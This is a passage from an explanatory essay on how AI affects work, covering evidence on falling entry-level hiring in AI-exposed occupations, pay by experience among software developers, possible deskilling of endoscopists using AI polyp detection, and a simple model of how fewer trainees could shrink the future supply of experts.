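Gains across ordinary jobs have been much smaller. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 study of eleven Danish occupations in which people who used chatbots reported saving about 2.8% of their working hours, or roughly one hour in a 37-hour week. Those workers had much weaker models than are available now and, unlike the support agents, not all of them had a tool designed for their job.

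Higher output per person can lead a company to hire more people or fewer. If agents work 15% faster and the number of chats stays the same, the company can handle them with 13% fewer agents.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Employment has since weakened for young Americans in customer support, software development and other occupations that AI can affect. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which first appeared in August 2025 and was updated a year later. The study uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for American employers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month.

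The researchers divided occupations into five groups according to how much of the work language models could affect, which they call exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022, instead of 89. The shortfall is therefore

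1 − 89 ÷ 110 = 19%.

It was 15% in the data up to July 2025. Over the whole period, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

Nearly all of the divergence arose because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people did not start leaving those jobs at a higher rate. Total employment in the sample grew by 6%, and even the most exposed group grew by 4%, so these records show no sign of mass job losses.

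The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its Claude models mostly hand over tasks (automation) or mostly get help doing them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand over tasks, but found no such pattern where they mostly get help. For each standard deviation of additional automation, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10% lower, while the difference for people in their forties was under 1%.

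One possible reason is that AI is better at knowledge that people have written down than at knowledge they pick up on the job, which is the kind McDermott struggled to get out of Digital's experts. Occupations that rely on experience had faster employment growth for older workers.

### How much of the decline is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, many of them for graduates, and could have declined for other reasons. The researchers tested several of these by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25:

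| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

The last estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the true gap could be zero.

Adjusting for education halves the gap. The smaller figure is the better guide to AI's effect if something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if AI is especially good at what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure, and the larger figure is better.

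The timing also makes the decline harder to attribute to AI, because exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed jobs, they have lost about 30 points since mid-2020. Of these, 13 reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took them below their 2018–2019 position. That later decline continued for more than three years, including after interest rates had peaked, so a temporary slump does not explain it very well.

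Other researchers put more weight on different causes. Frank and colleagues found that AI-exposed jobs were already declining before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that much of the link between AI and hiring disappears after accounting for remote work. Rodgers and Kassens, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, blame the business cycle. When employers neither hire nor fire many people, those looking for a first job suffer most. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that large language models have had only small effects on the labor market.

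ADP's customers are also not typical of the whole economy, so the 19% shortfall is not a national figure. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster than others.

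AI probably explains part of the fall in entry-level hiring for office work, especially since the decline follows how people use AI. But plausible estimates of the effect vary widely, and some are fairly small.

### 1.5 million missing jobs

A broader estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches jobs and skills, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to a summary in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

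This method can show that something changed, but not what. The shortfall of about 4.5% built up over roughly seven years, so growth about 0.7 percentage points a year slower than before would be enough to produce it. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring as possible causes.

Its data on job advertisements point more directly to AI, although the effect is small. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average. The share hardly changed across the broader economy.

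### Pay by level of experience

Pay is the most direct measure of what skill is worth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut*, reports figures for American software developers from a study by the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code, a nonprofit that supports women in computing:

| Job advertisements for software developers | Early 2022 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
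| Median pay, senior | $137,000 | $173,000 |
| Median pay, entry-level | about $95,000 | about $114,000 |
| Share asking for two years' experience or less | 19.3% | 14.1% |
| Share asking for ten years or more | 10.7% | 15.9% |

Advertised pay for senior developers was 44% above entry-level pay in 2022 and 52% above it in 2026. After adjusting for the roughly 15% rise in consumer prices over that period, senior pay grew by about 10% and entry-level pay by about 4%. Entry-level pay has slipped since peaking at around $118,000 in late 2025.

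In these figures, experience has become more valuable in an occupation where AI is especially capable, the opposite of what the support agents' results would suggest. This may be because AI does a different part of each job. The support assistant gave novices some of what experts knew. A coding agent can do the simple programming that beginners used to do, but an experienced developer still has to decide what to build and judge whether the result is good. That fits Autor and Thompson's theory that pay rises when automation removes the simpler tasks. Their theory also predicts fewer jobs, but the number of software developers has kept growing since 2023, presumably because demand for software has grown too.

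Shrinidhi Rao of the Burning Glass Institute, who worked on the study, told Lichtenberg that "the bar is going up" and that paralegals, marketing assistants and data scientists face the same pattern. The consultancy PwC analysed more than a billion job advertisements and similarly found that entry-level roles exposed to AI increasingly require skills that beginners are unlikely to have (Fortune, 2026).

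But the payroll data do not show a growing reward for experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay trends differed little by age or exposure to AI. Among software developers, pay grew somewhat faster for 22- to 25-year-olds than for older workers after ChatGPT's release, although the difference had shrunk by mid-2026.

Both kinds of data have weaknesses. If employers hire only the strongest beginners, average pay for beginners can rise even as most applicants' prospects get worse. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of income in many exposed jobs. Advertisements show the pay offered, which may differ from what people earn, and the mix of jobs behind the median changes from year to year. It is therefore too early to say that AI has raised the value of experience in general. But neither source shows experienced workers' pay collapsing towards the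 cost of running a model, as Hanson's theory predicts if AI could do their whole job.

### Endoscopists without their AI

People may lose a skill if they stop practising it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that could turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous growth.

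Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to help detect polyps during colonoscopy. They compared only examinations done without the software, in the three months before and after its introduction. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in 39 more patients in the second period.

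The fall has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. But the study was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or season between the two periods may have affected the result. The review searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI and found only this study.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, had 13 endoscopists work without AI, then with it, and then without it again, over 5,013 examinations in total. These are the shares in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

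| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. They seem to have kept part of the gain afterwards, but their patients in the last phase were older and more likely to have symptoms. After adjustment for such differences, these doctors were about as good as before they used AI. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

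The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could disappear once doctors go back to searching for themselves. They also cite research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on, which could explain how the habit of searching weakens.

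The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a final detection rate between about 23% and 31%, and the lower end would be a fall of five percentage points. One of the less experienced doctors did only 14 examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors also had about 17 more months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

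Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the software arrived. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weak so far. The Polish result is still a good reason to keep testing doctors without the software, because they need their own skill when it fails or misses something.

### Where the next experts come from

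Fewer beginners and less practice could together make expertise scarce. Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (2026) that AI has cut a hidden subsidy for training.

Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $80,000 a year and spends $20,000 of a senior lawyer's time on teaching. If the trainee's routine work is worth $100,000, the training costs the firm nothing. If AI can do the same work for $30,000, the firm loses $70,000 a year on each trainee it employs instead. It could accept that loss to have an experienced lawyer later, but a rival that trained nobody could hire that lawyer away. Each firm may therefore leave the training to others, even if they all want experienced lawyers.

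The effect on the number of experts takes a long time to appear. In a stable profession,

experts = people who start each year × years each works as an expert.

Suppose 100 people enter a profession each year, and each spends ten years learning and then 30 years as an expert. The profession will have 3,000 experts. If the number of entrants falls by 19%, it will eventually have only 2,430. The number of experts doesn't change for the first ten years, because the people already in training continue to qualify, so employers get little warning. If each expert also became about a fifth worse at working without AI, as in the Polish study, the profession could do about 36% less work without AI.

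AI could also make up for the loss by helping people learn faster. The support agents took two months to reach a standard that otherwise took more than six. If training in this profession also took a third of the time, each person would spend about 36.7 years as an expert, and there would be 81 × 36.7 ≈ 2,970 experts, nearly as many as before.

Some evidence suggests that people can learn faster this way. The support agents kept part of their improvement when the assistant was offline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who trained without it, although the study included only six doctors. The Norwegian trial found no lasting benefit. None of these studies followed anyone from beginner to expert, and reaching the six-month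 standard in customer support requires much less learning than a ten-year apprenticeship.

How beginners use the tools probably also matters. Rao warned Lichtenberg that employers' enthusiasm for AI could leave entry-level staff "not developing any of their skills on the job". A trainee who has AI write every contract may produce good ones from the first week but still be unable to spot a bad one years later.

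Expertise could therefore become scarce even as routine work gets cheaper. Suppose an accountant charges $100 an hour for both routine returns and difficult cases. If AI does the routine returns for the equivalent of $10 an hour, the accountant can't charge much more than that for them. The rate for difficult cases might rise to $150 an hour as fewer people learn to handle them. The higher pay for experts attracts people to the profession, but beginners can do only the $10 work, so it doesn't help them afford the years of training.

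The experts keep this advantage only until AI can do the difficult cases. In the example, the shortage begins after ten years, and AI may be able to do them by then. If it can't, employers will have to wait up to another ten years for new experts, or less if the training tools work.
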